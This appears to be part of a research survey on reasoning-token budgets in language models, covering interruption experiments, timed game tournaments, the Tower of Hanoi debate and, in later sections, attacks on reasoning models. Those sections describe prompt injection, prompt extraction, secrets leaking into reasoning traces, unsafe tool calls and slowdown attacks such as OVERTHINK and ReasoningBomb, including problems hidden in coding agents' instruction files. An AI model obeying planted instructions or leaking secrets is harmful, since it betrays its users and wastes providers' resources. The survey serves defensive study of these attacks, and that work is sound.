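Simulation is a sound way to study a token limit that the model doesn't know about, but it cannot show what a model would skip if it knew its budget. The study's main results allow a rough check of the simulation. In a separate run where Gemini 3 Flash's responses appear to have stopped at about 2,000 tokens, the model scored 35.1%, compared with 31.1% in the simulation.

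Models often write much more than they need to reach an answer. The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen-8B, to write less. Its average response on the four benchmarks shrank from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. On one problem, the original model took 7,434 tokens to reach an answer that the retrained model reached in 1,339. The original had factorised the same numbers several times and rewritten its final check in three forms.

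### Stopping a model and asking for its answer

A model gets no credit if a cap stops it without warning after the right answer appears in its reasoning trace but before it gives a final answer. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by interrupting models and requiring an answer.

Their experiment has two stages. In the first, the model *M* works on a question *q* without interruption and produces a complete reasoning trace. The researchers then keep only the first fraction *X* of that trace, written *r*<sub>:*X*</sub>, and add an interruption message *i*. In the second stage, the model continues from there:

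*M*(*q*, *r*<sub>:*X*</sub>, *i*) → (*r*′, *a*′),

where *r*′ is any further reasoning and *a*′ is the new answer. The main measure is the probability that *a*′ is correct at each cut point. The cut points were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the original trace.

The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and Magistral-Small-1.2, all of which are openly available. Providers of closed models do not let outsiders interrupt a reasoning trace and restart it. The tasks were 500 GSM8K problems, MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS averaged more than six minutes per LiveCodeBench problem, so a user might well want to interrupt it.

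A hard interrupt forces the model to stop reasoning. One version only closes the reasoning trace. A stricter version also starts the answer in the required format, such as the box for a mathematics result.

Accuracy was mostly higher when the models were interrupted later, so they behaved much like the anytime algorithms that Dean and Boddy described, provided the interruption forced them to answer. The exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on some tasks when interrupted than when left to finish.

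The harm from stopping early depended on the difficulty of the problem. Wu and colleagues grouped AIME problems by the length of their complete traces. Interruptions did the most harm on problems with mid-length traces. They made almost no difference on those with the shortest traces and little difference on those with the longest, which the models usually got wrong anyway.

These cut points are fractions of a finished trace, not fixed token budgets. Thirty percent of a trace may be a few hundred tokens on one problem and many thousands on another, and an evaluator can't calculate that length until the model has finished once. The experiment shows how useful a partly completed trace is, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do in 2,000 tokens still has to run it with that limit.

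### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Models often kept reasoning after their reasoning trace was closed. After early hard interrupts on AIME and LiveCodeBench, they sometimes wrote final answers up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one programming answer, the model filled the program with comments such as "So I'm stuck again" as it proposed a rule, tested it on the examples, rejected it and tried again.

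The stricter interrupt shortened answers to mathematics problems but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming tasks, where the model could keep reasoning in the code comments. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in a follow-up test, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. When asked for a person's age, it answered 12, then worked through the problem and got 24.

Graphs that plot accuracy against the length of the reasoning trace are unreliable when reasoning leaks into the answer, because they don't count the leaked reasoning. A model may appear to do well with very little reasoning when it has used just as many tokens in the answer instead. A budget that covers both the trace and the answer avoids this problem.

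### Asking a model to hurry

A soft interrupt is a message, inserted partway through the reasoning trace, that the user wants an answer soon. The model may keep reasoning after it. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after this message, while the length of Magistral's output changed little. When the message came 90% of the way through the trace, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens to discuss the request.

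On the easier benchmarks, accuracy stayed about the same. On AIME and LiveCodeBench it fell by up to 30%, and the researchers traced much of the loss to what they call panic. The term refers only to an output pattern in which the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context.

In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of those wins the grand prize. The chance of the grand prize, given any prize, is therefore 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, the model ended its reasoning and set up the right division, but wrote the answer as 1 in 105.

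GPT-OSS-20B panicked most often when the request came early. On AIME, it did so in 30.5% of runs interrupted at the 30% point but only 4.6% of those interrupted at 90%. On LiveCodeBench, the rate stayed between about 5% and 8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often, in 52.8% of runs compared with 30.7% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Panic's share of the lost accuracy is less clear. Wu and colleagues attribute over 90% of new errors to it in one place and up to 80% of the performance loss in another. The 1% rule is also only a rough guide, because a model that is nearly finished may have good reason to stop at once. When the researchers labelled 50 cases by hand, their labels matched the rule 90% of the time.

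Short reasoning protects a model from a silent cap, but it did not protect the model from being interrupted. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B use Chain of Draft, a method that keeps each reasoning step very short. When they interrupted it at the 30% point on AIME, the panic rate rose from 3.8% to 13.1%, and accuracy fell further than it did with ordinary reasoning. Hard interrupts still caused leakage, with answers to programming problems growing to about six times their normal length.

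### New information partway through

People also interrupt to correct a mistake or change the task. By then, the model has used part of its budget on the wrong problem, so it has to revise its work or start again.

To test this, Wu and colleagues altered each question, then supplied an update partway through the trace that restored the original. One original question asks for the greatest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length. The altered version asks for the smallest perimeter when two sides are 10 units and the third side's length is a prime number. The update changes the correct answer from 22 to 31, so a model that ignores the update will be wrong.

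Accuracy generally fell further the later the update arrived, with losses of up to 60%. At the 30% cut point, about 80% of the errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model treated the update as suspect and kept working on the old problem. It did this even though the researchers had told it in its instructions that updates might come and what they would look like. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify these errors, and its labels matched theirs in 88% of the 50 cases they checked by hand.

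After the update, the researchers inserted a short passage, written as if by the model, stating that the update had come from the user and that the model needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME, but Qwen3 still did poorly when programming tasks changed late. Where the passage worked, updating usually took fewer tokens than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its original reasoning tokens, however late the change came.

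Doubting an update can be reasonable, though, because a model that accepted every correction inserted into its work would be an easy target for prompt injection. The model needs information about who sent the update, which the added passage supplied.

These results all come from models small enough for researchers to run themselves, so they may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. Wu and colleagues tried to approximate the test on GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its hidden reasoning and asking it to reason in its visible answer. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so this is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

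### Playing against the clock

A wall-clock deadline tests the whole system, including the provider's servers and the harness. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026) describes a tournament of Risk, a board game in which players conquer territories. Each model had 90 seconds to plan a turn, 90 seconds to carry it out and 15 seconds to place troops. The first player to control 65% of the territories won.

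Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 won four and Kimi K2.6 won two. If the models were equally strong, a result this uneven would occur about once in 67,000 tournaments. GPT-5.1 did better than newer OpenAI models in a separate set of 32 games.

Under these rules, a good plan has no effect if it arrives late or the game software cannot read it. Ekne lists overlong planning, fallback moves after a timeout and badly formatted output among the things that hurt players. The published results do not include the number of turns each model lost in these ways, but such losses do not seem to explain who won. Claude made cleaner moves than Gemini, but Gemini captured at least six territories on 38.7% of its turns, compared with 28.9% for Claude.

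In a second tournament, four models again did the planning, but Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, cheap model, carried out every plan. Claude's plans won ten games, Gemini's and GPT-5.5's won eight each, and Kimi's won six. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 82% of the time. Most of Gemini's earlier lead therefore seems to have come from carrying out turns within the time limit, though 32 games are too few to rule out moderate differences in planning. OpenAI's entry had also changed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 between the two tournaments.

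Splitting the work may also save money. In 15 games between three Gemini set-ups, a strong planner paired with a fast executor won eight and cost $2.80 in total. The strong model alone won four and cost $6.28. If all three set-ups were equally good, the pair would still win at least eight games about 9% of the time, so the saving is clearer than any gain in strength.

Ekne reports no untimed games, so the tournaments show which systems coped best with these deadlines but not how much the deadlines hurt any system's performance. A test of resilience would need the same systems to play each other again with much more time.

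### Running out of room or failing to reason?

A model scores zero whether it runs out of tokens or cannot solve the problem. In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public argument over which of these explained the failures it reported.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make steadily harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens.

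Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain number of disks, about eight for most models. The reasoning traces also became shorter near that point, even though plenty of the budget remained. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the models were running out of tokens or choosing to stop. Some had written that they would end the list there "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Lawsen as intending the reply as "obvious satire". Many people took it seriously, partly because it identified real problems in the experiment.

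The argument about space rests on a calculation. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives the following totals.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks but leaves ample room for eight. The first version of the reply assumed that models repeated the whole list after every move, which would have used up the limit at about seven disks and explained the collapse. Readers pointed out that models do not do this. The corrected version concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and argues that models misjudge how much room they have.

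The position of the first mistake is strong evidence against that explanation. A model that runs out of room, or stops early to save space, should leave a list with no mistakes up to the point where it stops. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, after roughly 400 tokens of the list. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 moves. The revision also dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the model could have run out of room.

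Each move in a long list is another chance to make a mistake, so a low error rate could still explain many failures. A model that got one move in 40 wrong would have a 0.2% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks. But at that rate it would also fail more than half of the five-disk puzzles, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every time, so the error rate must rise as the puzzle grows. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens did not prevent the collapse.

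Asking for a Tower of Hanoi solution in short stages tests more directly whether a model fails because it runs out of space. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. No answer came near the output limit, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, with ten trials at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves that shifted disks back and forth without progress.

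Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate. The programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out by hand. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the method in the prompt did not help the models they tested. The two results are compatible, because a model may know a procedure and still make mistakes when following it for hundreds of steps.

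Having a model work in stages also does not show what goes wrong at each step. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks it to write both its next move and the resulting position. A wrong move means the model has misapplied the strategy, while a correct move with a wrong position means it has lost track of the disks. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier text cannot confuse it.

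A larger context window lets a model write out longer solutions, but the model can still run out of space. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, which has a 400,000-token window. At 10 tokens a move, the window can fit a solution for 15 disks but not for 16.

One of Lawsen's objections was correct. Another of Apple's puzzles asks for a way to take pairs of actors and agents across a river, with rules about who may be left with whom. The boat held three people, and with six or more pairs no solution exists, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that could not be solved. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and point out that their models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reliably solved a puzzle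 with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The model also used the most tokens on the puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although their solutions are far shorter than the solution for 100 pairs, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to the token budget a model needs.

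## Does more reasoning protect a model from attack or expose it?

Longer reasoning can protect a model or expose it. It gives the model more chance to detect that a planted instruction did not come from its user, but it also produces more text for an attacker to read, steer or prolong. In most experiments so far, extra reasoning has protected the final answer when the model had a clear rule to apply. It has helped much less with requests whose harmfulness is debatable, and it has backfired when attackers could see the reasoning trace or wanted to make it longer.

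### A clear rule and more time to apply it

The standard defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked examples. Ordinary training adjusts a model *f* to minimise its average loss, a measure of error, over inputs *x* with correct answers *y*. Adversarial training minimises

E[ max<sub>*t* ∈ *T*</sub> loss(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ],

where *T* is a set of alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged. The model therefore practises on the worst alteration in the set. The weakness is that the developer must choose *T* in advance, and an attacker can look for something outside it.

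In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked whether reasoning could help without that foreknowledge. They attacked two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had not been trained against these particular attacks. They varied the attacker's resources and the model's inference compute separately and measured the attack success rate at each combination.

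In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack succeed more often, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

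When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by seven, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. To comply, the model had to solve the problem and then multiply the result, which it apparently couldn't manage with very little reasoning. With somewhat more reasoning it could obey the attacker, and with more still it could work out that it shouldn't. A low attack success rate at a very small reasoning budget may therefore reflect incompetence, so evaluators need the model's ordinary accuracy at the same budget to interpret it.

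The pattern also held for a more realistic task, in which the model answered factual questions using a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero.

Zaremba and colleagues also used a language model as an adaptive attacker, with up to 25 attempts and feedback after each failure. The attacker again succeeded less often on the mathematics tasks as compute increased, but this evidence is harder to interpret. The plots show the compute the defending model used over a whole series of attempts, which ends at the first success. If they show total compute, a series in which the attacker keeps failing will have a higher figure because it lasts longer.

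Extra reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. The adaptive attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute, often by rewriting a request to remove its harmful purpose. The model then gave general information that its rules allowed, but the automatic grader still counted the reply as help with the original request. People also disagreed about some of these cases, and extra reasoning does not settle what a rule forbids.

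Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped protect the model against 35 known jailbreaks, which did not adapt to it. They scored each of 60 harmful requests by the worst tenth of the model's responses, and that score improved almost steadily with compute.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried every prompt at the other four.

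| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of 80 prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers had to do roughly twice as much work to succeed at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. There were 20 successes per level, so if every attempt had the same chance of working, each average has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. The three middle levels are therefore statistically indistinguishable, and the gap between the lowest and highest is only about twice its standard error. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because level 1 was tested on prompts that had already worked against higher levels, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had worked against lower ones.

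Zaremba and colleagues compare extra reasoning to giving a judge more time without improving the law. A model must also tell instructions from data and know rules that cover the case. Their experiments test only how well a model applies those rules to unusual inputs.

More reasoning helps on average, but not in every case. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on responses with a median amount. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison cannot show that longer reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing input could both prolong the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer.

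An attacker can also try to remove the protection by getting the model to reason less. One such attack worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. A provider can at least watch for unusually short reasoning traces.

### When attackers can see the trace

OpenAI published little detail about how it made its models reason more. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to set the length of each reasoning trace, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and prompted the model to continue if it tried to stop early.

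When the researchers judged only the final answer, their results largely matched OpenAI's. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of prompt injections that QwQ-32B resisted rose from about 35% to 75%. Its resistance to prompt extraction, in which a user tries to obtain a secret from the model's instructions, rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the instructions told the model what to protect or ignore. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget.

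Wu and colleagues then checked whether the forbidden material appeared anywhere in the reasoning trace, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B resisted about 90% of prompt injections with 100 reasoning tokens and fewer than 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

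These findings are compatible. A model may write down a secret while reasoning about whether to reveal it, then withhold it from its answer. In that case, only someone who can read the reasoning trace learns the secret.

Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a short argument. Let *E<sub>L</sub>* be the event that forbidden text appears within the first *L* tokens of the trace. A trace that contains such text in its first 1,000 tokens still contains it after 2,000, so the probability of *E<sub>L</sub>* can never fall as *L* grows. If every new token also has at least a probability *p* of being forbidden, then

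Pr(*E<sub>L</sub>*) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.0001, the chance of a leak is at least 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

The first step is certain, but it shows only that the chance of a leak cannot fall as the trace grows. The second step assumes that the risk per token never drops below *p*, which may be false. Suppose the risk starts at 0.001 per token and halves every 100 tokens, perhaps because the model writes early in the trace that it will not repeat the secret. The chance of a leak then levels off at about 18%, however long the trace becomes.

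A constant risk per token also fits the measurements poorly. If R1-Qwen-14B had kept failing at the rate implied by its first 100 tokens, it would have failed on 88% of injections by 2,000 tokens and on nearly all long before 16,000. If its final resistance was close to 20%, the risk per token must have fallen as the reasoning trace grew, or some prompts must have been much riskier than others.

The argument also depends on what counts as harm. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change the model's answer or actions, so text that appears only in the reasoning trace may not matter. But a leaked password or dangerous instructions matter wherever they appear, so the steep fall in robustness to prompt injection is less worrying in practice than the fall for prompt extraction.

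Hiding the trace removes only part of this risk, because some models can use tools while they reason, and hiding the text does not undo an email sent or a file deleted partway through. Wu and colleagues simulated tool use by letting open models write tool calls in their traces. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. These models had no built-in ability to use tools, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often commercial agents would fail in this way.

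Determined attackers can sometimes extract hidden traces too. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants exposed the hidden reasoning of both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Do robust models gain more from reasoning?

Extra reasoning gave OpenAI's models little protection against altered images. In tests on a version of o1 that accepts images, photographs with small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels fooled the model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of compute tested. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Longer reasoning does little for a model that cannot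 make sense of the altered image, because it has nothing reliable to reason about.

The hypothesis predicts that robust models gain the most. McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that answer questions about images: LLaVA, which had no adversarial training; FARE, which had a little; and Delta2, which had a lot. The attacker could inspect each model's internals and adjust the image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The prompt either contained no defensive text or included a description, stated up to five times, that the model should trust over the image. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed across 12 combinations of image and question.

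| Model | Small changes, no defensive text | Small changes, text five times | Large changes, no defensive text | Large changes, text five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Under large changes, the defensive text made an attack on Delta2 about 2.5 times as long, compared with 1.2 times for LLaVA. FARE benefited more when the changes were small, which made them closer to those in its training.

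The results fit the hypothesis, but the extra compute came from a longer prompt, not from additional reasoning. Including the text once accounted for most of Delta2's gain, raising the average from 25.4 steps to 50.8. In one published example, the question asks for a ball's shape and the text describes the ball as round, which gives the model the correct answer. The experiment is better evidence that robust models can follow defensive instructions under attack than that they benefit more from reasoning.

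McDonald and colleagues did test written reasoning, asking models to classify 200 altered photographs, first directly and then after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for LLaVA, 9.5 for FARE and 11 for Delta2. They report that only the gains for FARE and Delta2 are statistically significant, but FARE's gain exceeds LLaVA's by just six photographs. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points.

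The closest match to OpenAI's experiment used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens significantly improved the model's accuracy on the altered photographs only after the researchers had made its image-processing component more robust.

This preparation can reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, where LLaVA reached 82% with reasoning, while FARE and Delta2 reached 71% and 72.5%. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend the preparation mainly for systems where security matters most.

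All these tests use images, and most use small models, so it is unclear whether the hypothesis extends to text. One OpenAI result fits the hypothesis poorly. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacker access to the model's internals and let it insert "soft tokens", strings of numbers that correspond to no real word. Such inputs should be unlike anything in the training data, yet longer reasoning still helped on nearly all the mathematics tasks. But attacks with enough soft tokens still worked at every level of reasoning tested.

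The form of the reasoning may matter too. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models that reason in about ten internal vectors instead of readable words, which saves a lot of computation. The attacker added five chosen tokens to the start of each GSM8K problem without changing the correct answer. The accuracy of CODI, one of these models, fell from 56% to 3.9%. Llama 3.2 1B, the model CODI was built from, reasoned in words and fell from 40.7% to 25.3%.

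Part of that difference may come from the attack, which searches for tokens that make a particular wrong answer more likely. This is probably easier when only ten vectors separate the question from the answer than when hundreds of words do. Chen and colleagues also tested models that use vectors to reason about images and found that replacing the vectors with zeros barely affected accuracy, which suggests that this reasoning has little influence on the answer and so can do little to protect it.

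### Making a model waste its budget

Some attackers want only to make the model use more tokens. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that hides an irrelevant but laborious problem in material the model reads for its user. The model works on both problems but usually answers only the user's question. In the best-known result, the attack made o1 write 46 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

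That figure depends as much on the questions as on the attack. Without the attack, o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens per SQuAD question and 1,300 per question on a set of murder mysteries. Under attack, it used 7,440 and 7,710. The totals under attack are almost the same, but the increase is 46-fold for SQuAD and sixfold for the mysteries. The hidden problem seems to add a roughly fixed amount of work, so the number of added tokens is a better measure of the attack than the multiple. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, 7,000 extra tokens would cost 28 cents.

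Kumar and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves accuracy intact. Accuracy barely changed on the factual questions, but their results show a small, fairly consistent loss on three kinds of puzzle that require several steps of reasoning. Across nine models, accuracy fell in 21 of 27 combinations of model and puzzle, and the average change over all 27 was a drop of 2.9 points. Each combination had only 50 questions, so the individual changes are weak evidence.

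In an updated version of the study, GPT-5 wrote about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack on one set of factual questions, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that models are becoming more vulnerable. But on SQuAD, o3-mini wrote more than GPT-5, at 4,900 tokens compared with 2,940. Kumar and colleagues also give no figure for Fable 5 without the attack, so it may write more in general.

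Coding agents are exposed because they read files that strangers have written. Kumar and colleagues hid problems in the instruction files that agents load for particular tasks. This multiplied reasoning tokens by 12.7 for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3 for Codex and 2.8 for Claude Code. All three agents still passed every test of their finished code. Claude Code looks the most resistant by this measure, but its output tokens rose more than fourfold, from 2,495 to 10,545. Agents can also waste tokens outside the reasoning trace by writing extra files, so a robustness test should count every token the agent generates.

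Attackers can also add a few meaningless tokens to the question itself. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) used access to two small models' internals to choose ten tokens for each question. On 50 GSM8K problems, the average trace of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens. The model's response time rose from 22 to 55 seconds, and its energy use nearly tripled.

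The same model's accuracy rose from 70% to 92%. Its normal traces were short, so the attack may have made it do useful work that it usually skipped. A second model, based on Qwen, wrote a trace nine times as long as usual, but its total output was only 3.6 times as long because its answers became shorter. Measuring only the trace therefore overstates the effect on the bill.

Other attacks are designed to cause wrong answers as well as long ones. CatAttack appends an irrelevant remark, such as a fact about cats, to a question. Kumar and colleagues report that the original CatAttack study found such remarks more than tripled the odds of a wrong answer. Si and colleagues used CatAttack as a comparison and found much weaker effects. The Llama model's average trace grew from 574 to 668 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, a difference of one question. With so few questions, their test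 cannot rule out a moderate effect, but it shows that the result depends on the models and questions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. An attacker can send these puzzles like any other user, without a poisoned document or access to the target model's internals. Liu and colleagues tested ten models and compared the puzzles with ordinary factual questions and with problems from the 2024 AIME. The table shows the average number of output tokens, including reasoning.

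| Model | Factual questions | AIME 2024 | Attack puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The puzzles produce about 16 times as many tokens as simple questions but only 1.6 times as many as competition problems. An attacker trying to waste a provider's money could therefore achieve much of the same effect by submitting old competition problems.

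The attack is hard to detect because its puzzles resemble legitimate problems. On one model, a combined check of inputs and outputs flagged 1.6% of the attack puzzles and 1.1% of the AIME problems. It caught every example of two cruder attacks, one of which used gibberish.

### How a long trace becomes a wrong answer

A cap on output tokens limits the bill but can turn a slowdown attack into an attack on accuracy. Suppose a model may use 8,000 tokens for its reasoning trace and answer together. It normally answers a particular question correctly with a 2,000-token trace and a 200-token answer. An attack that makes the trace five times as long would raise the total from 2,200 to 10,200 tokens, so the model hits the cap before it finishes reasoning, and the evaluator marks the question wrong. At $40 per million output tokens, the user pays 32 cents for the unfinished response, compared with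 about 9 cents for the normal one.

Under silent truncation, an attack that multiplies the length of every response by *m* has the same effect as dividing the cap by *m*, provided it changes nothing else. If *L* is the normal length and *B* is the cap, then

Pr(*mL* ≤ *B*) = Pr(*L* ≤ *B*/*m*).

A fivefold attack under an 8,000-token cap therefore leaves the model with the equivalent of 1,600 tokens. An evaluator who has already measured accuracy at different token budgets can use those results to estimate the loss of accuracy. In the rescoring study of mathematics questions described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.8% with an 8,000-token cap and 31.1% with a 2,000-token cap. A fourfold attack under the 8,000-token cap should therefore cut its score by more than half.

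Attacks like *OVERTHINK* that add a roughly fixed number of tokens, *a*, reduce the effective cap from *B* to *B* − *a*, so they can lower accuracy much more when the cap is small. If such an attack added 7,000 tokens, an 8,000-token cap would leave only 1,000 for the user's question, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 6.9% with 1,000 tokens. A 32,000-token cap would leave 25,000, which should be enough for most of the questions.

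These estimates assume that the attack does not affect the quality of the reasoning and that the system silently truncates the trace at the cap. The system could instead close the trace at the cap and require an answer, which often leads to a correct answer when the problem is partly solved. But if the model has used most of the trace on the attacker's problem, it may have little useful work to base that answer on.

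### What a cap costs honest users

Liu and colleagues simulated a small server that handled one request at a time to test the effect of caps. Honest users sent short factual questions. In the attacked runs, *ReasoningBomb* puzzles replaced 10% of those questions.

| Cap on response (tokens) | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, under attack | Computing time used by attack |
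|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

These shares imply that an attack puzzle took about 16 times as much computing time as an honest question under the largest cap, but only 3.4 times as much under the smallest. Capping responses therefore limited the damage. Part of the drop in honest requests comes from the experiment's design, because replacing a tenth of them with puzzles would reduce their number by 10% even if the puzzles took no longer to answer. Commercial servers usually process many requests together, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

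In the simulation, tight caps appear to do almost no harm because simple factual questions rarely need 4,000 tokens. They would do much more harm to users with harder questions. In the rescoring study, an 8,000-token cap cut Qwen-3.6-Plus's accuracy by more than half. Liu and colleagues note that providers often set caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason, which is also the range where the researchers' attack does the most damage.

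A low cap can also weaken the protection that longer reasoning gave QwQ-32B against prompt injection. A provider that cuts reasoning sharply to control costs may make its model easier to divert from its task, so tests of such a cap should include attacks meant to change the model's answer as well as those meant to prolong its reasoning.

A long response does not prove bad intent, either, because a student might send the same request as someone trying to run up a bill. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine models with ordinary-language requests for very long outputs, such as 1,200 trivia questions or the full text of an old book. Many responses approached or reached the 5,000-token limit. Adding a fixed reminder to be concise reduced the number of very long responses on most of the models. This is gentler than cutting a response off, but a user who wanted all 1,200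 questions would still get fewer than they asked for.

Removing the attack before the model reads it can also reduce accuracy. Kumar and colleagues had another model filter each document, keeping only what was relevant to the user's question. When the attacker had woven the hidden problem into the document's subject, filtering brought the number of reasoning tokens back to normal but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%, because it removed information the model needed. Paraphrasing the document left accuracy at 40%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of ten, which suggests this test used very few questions. Three commercial or open tools for detecting malicious prompts did not flag the attack.

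Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside material, so that a problem hidden in a web page could not raise the limit. They did not test this, and it is not always possible to tell from a question how hard it will be to answer. For example, "Is this contract safe to sign?" could refer to a contract of one page or 80.

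## How should an attacker's effort be counted?

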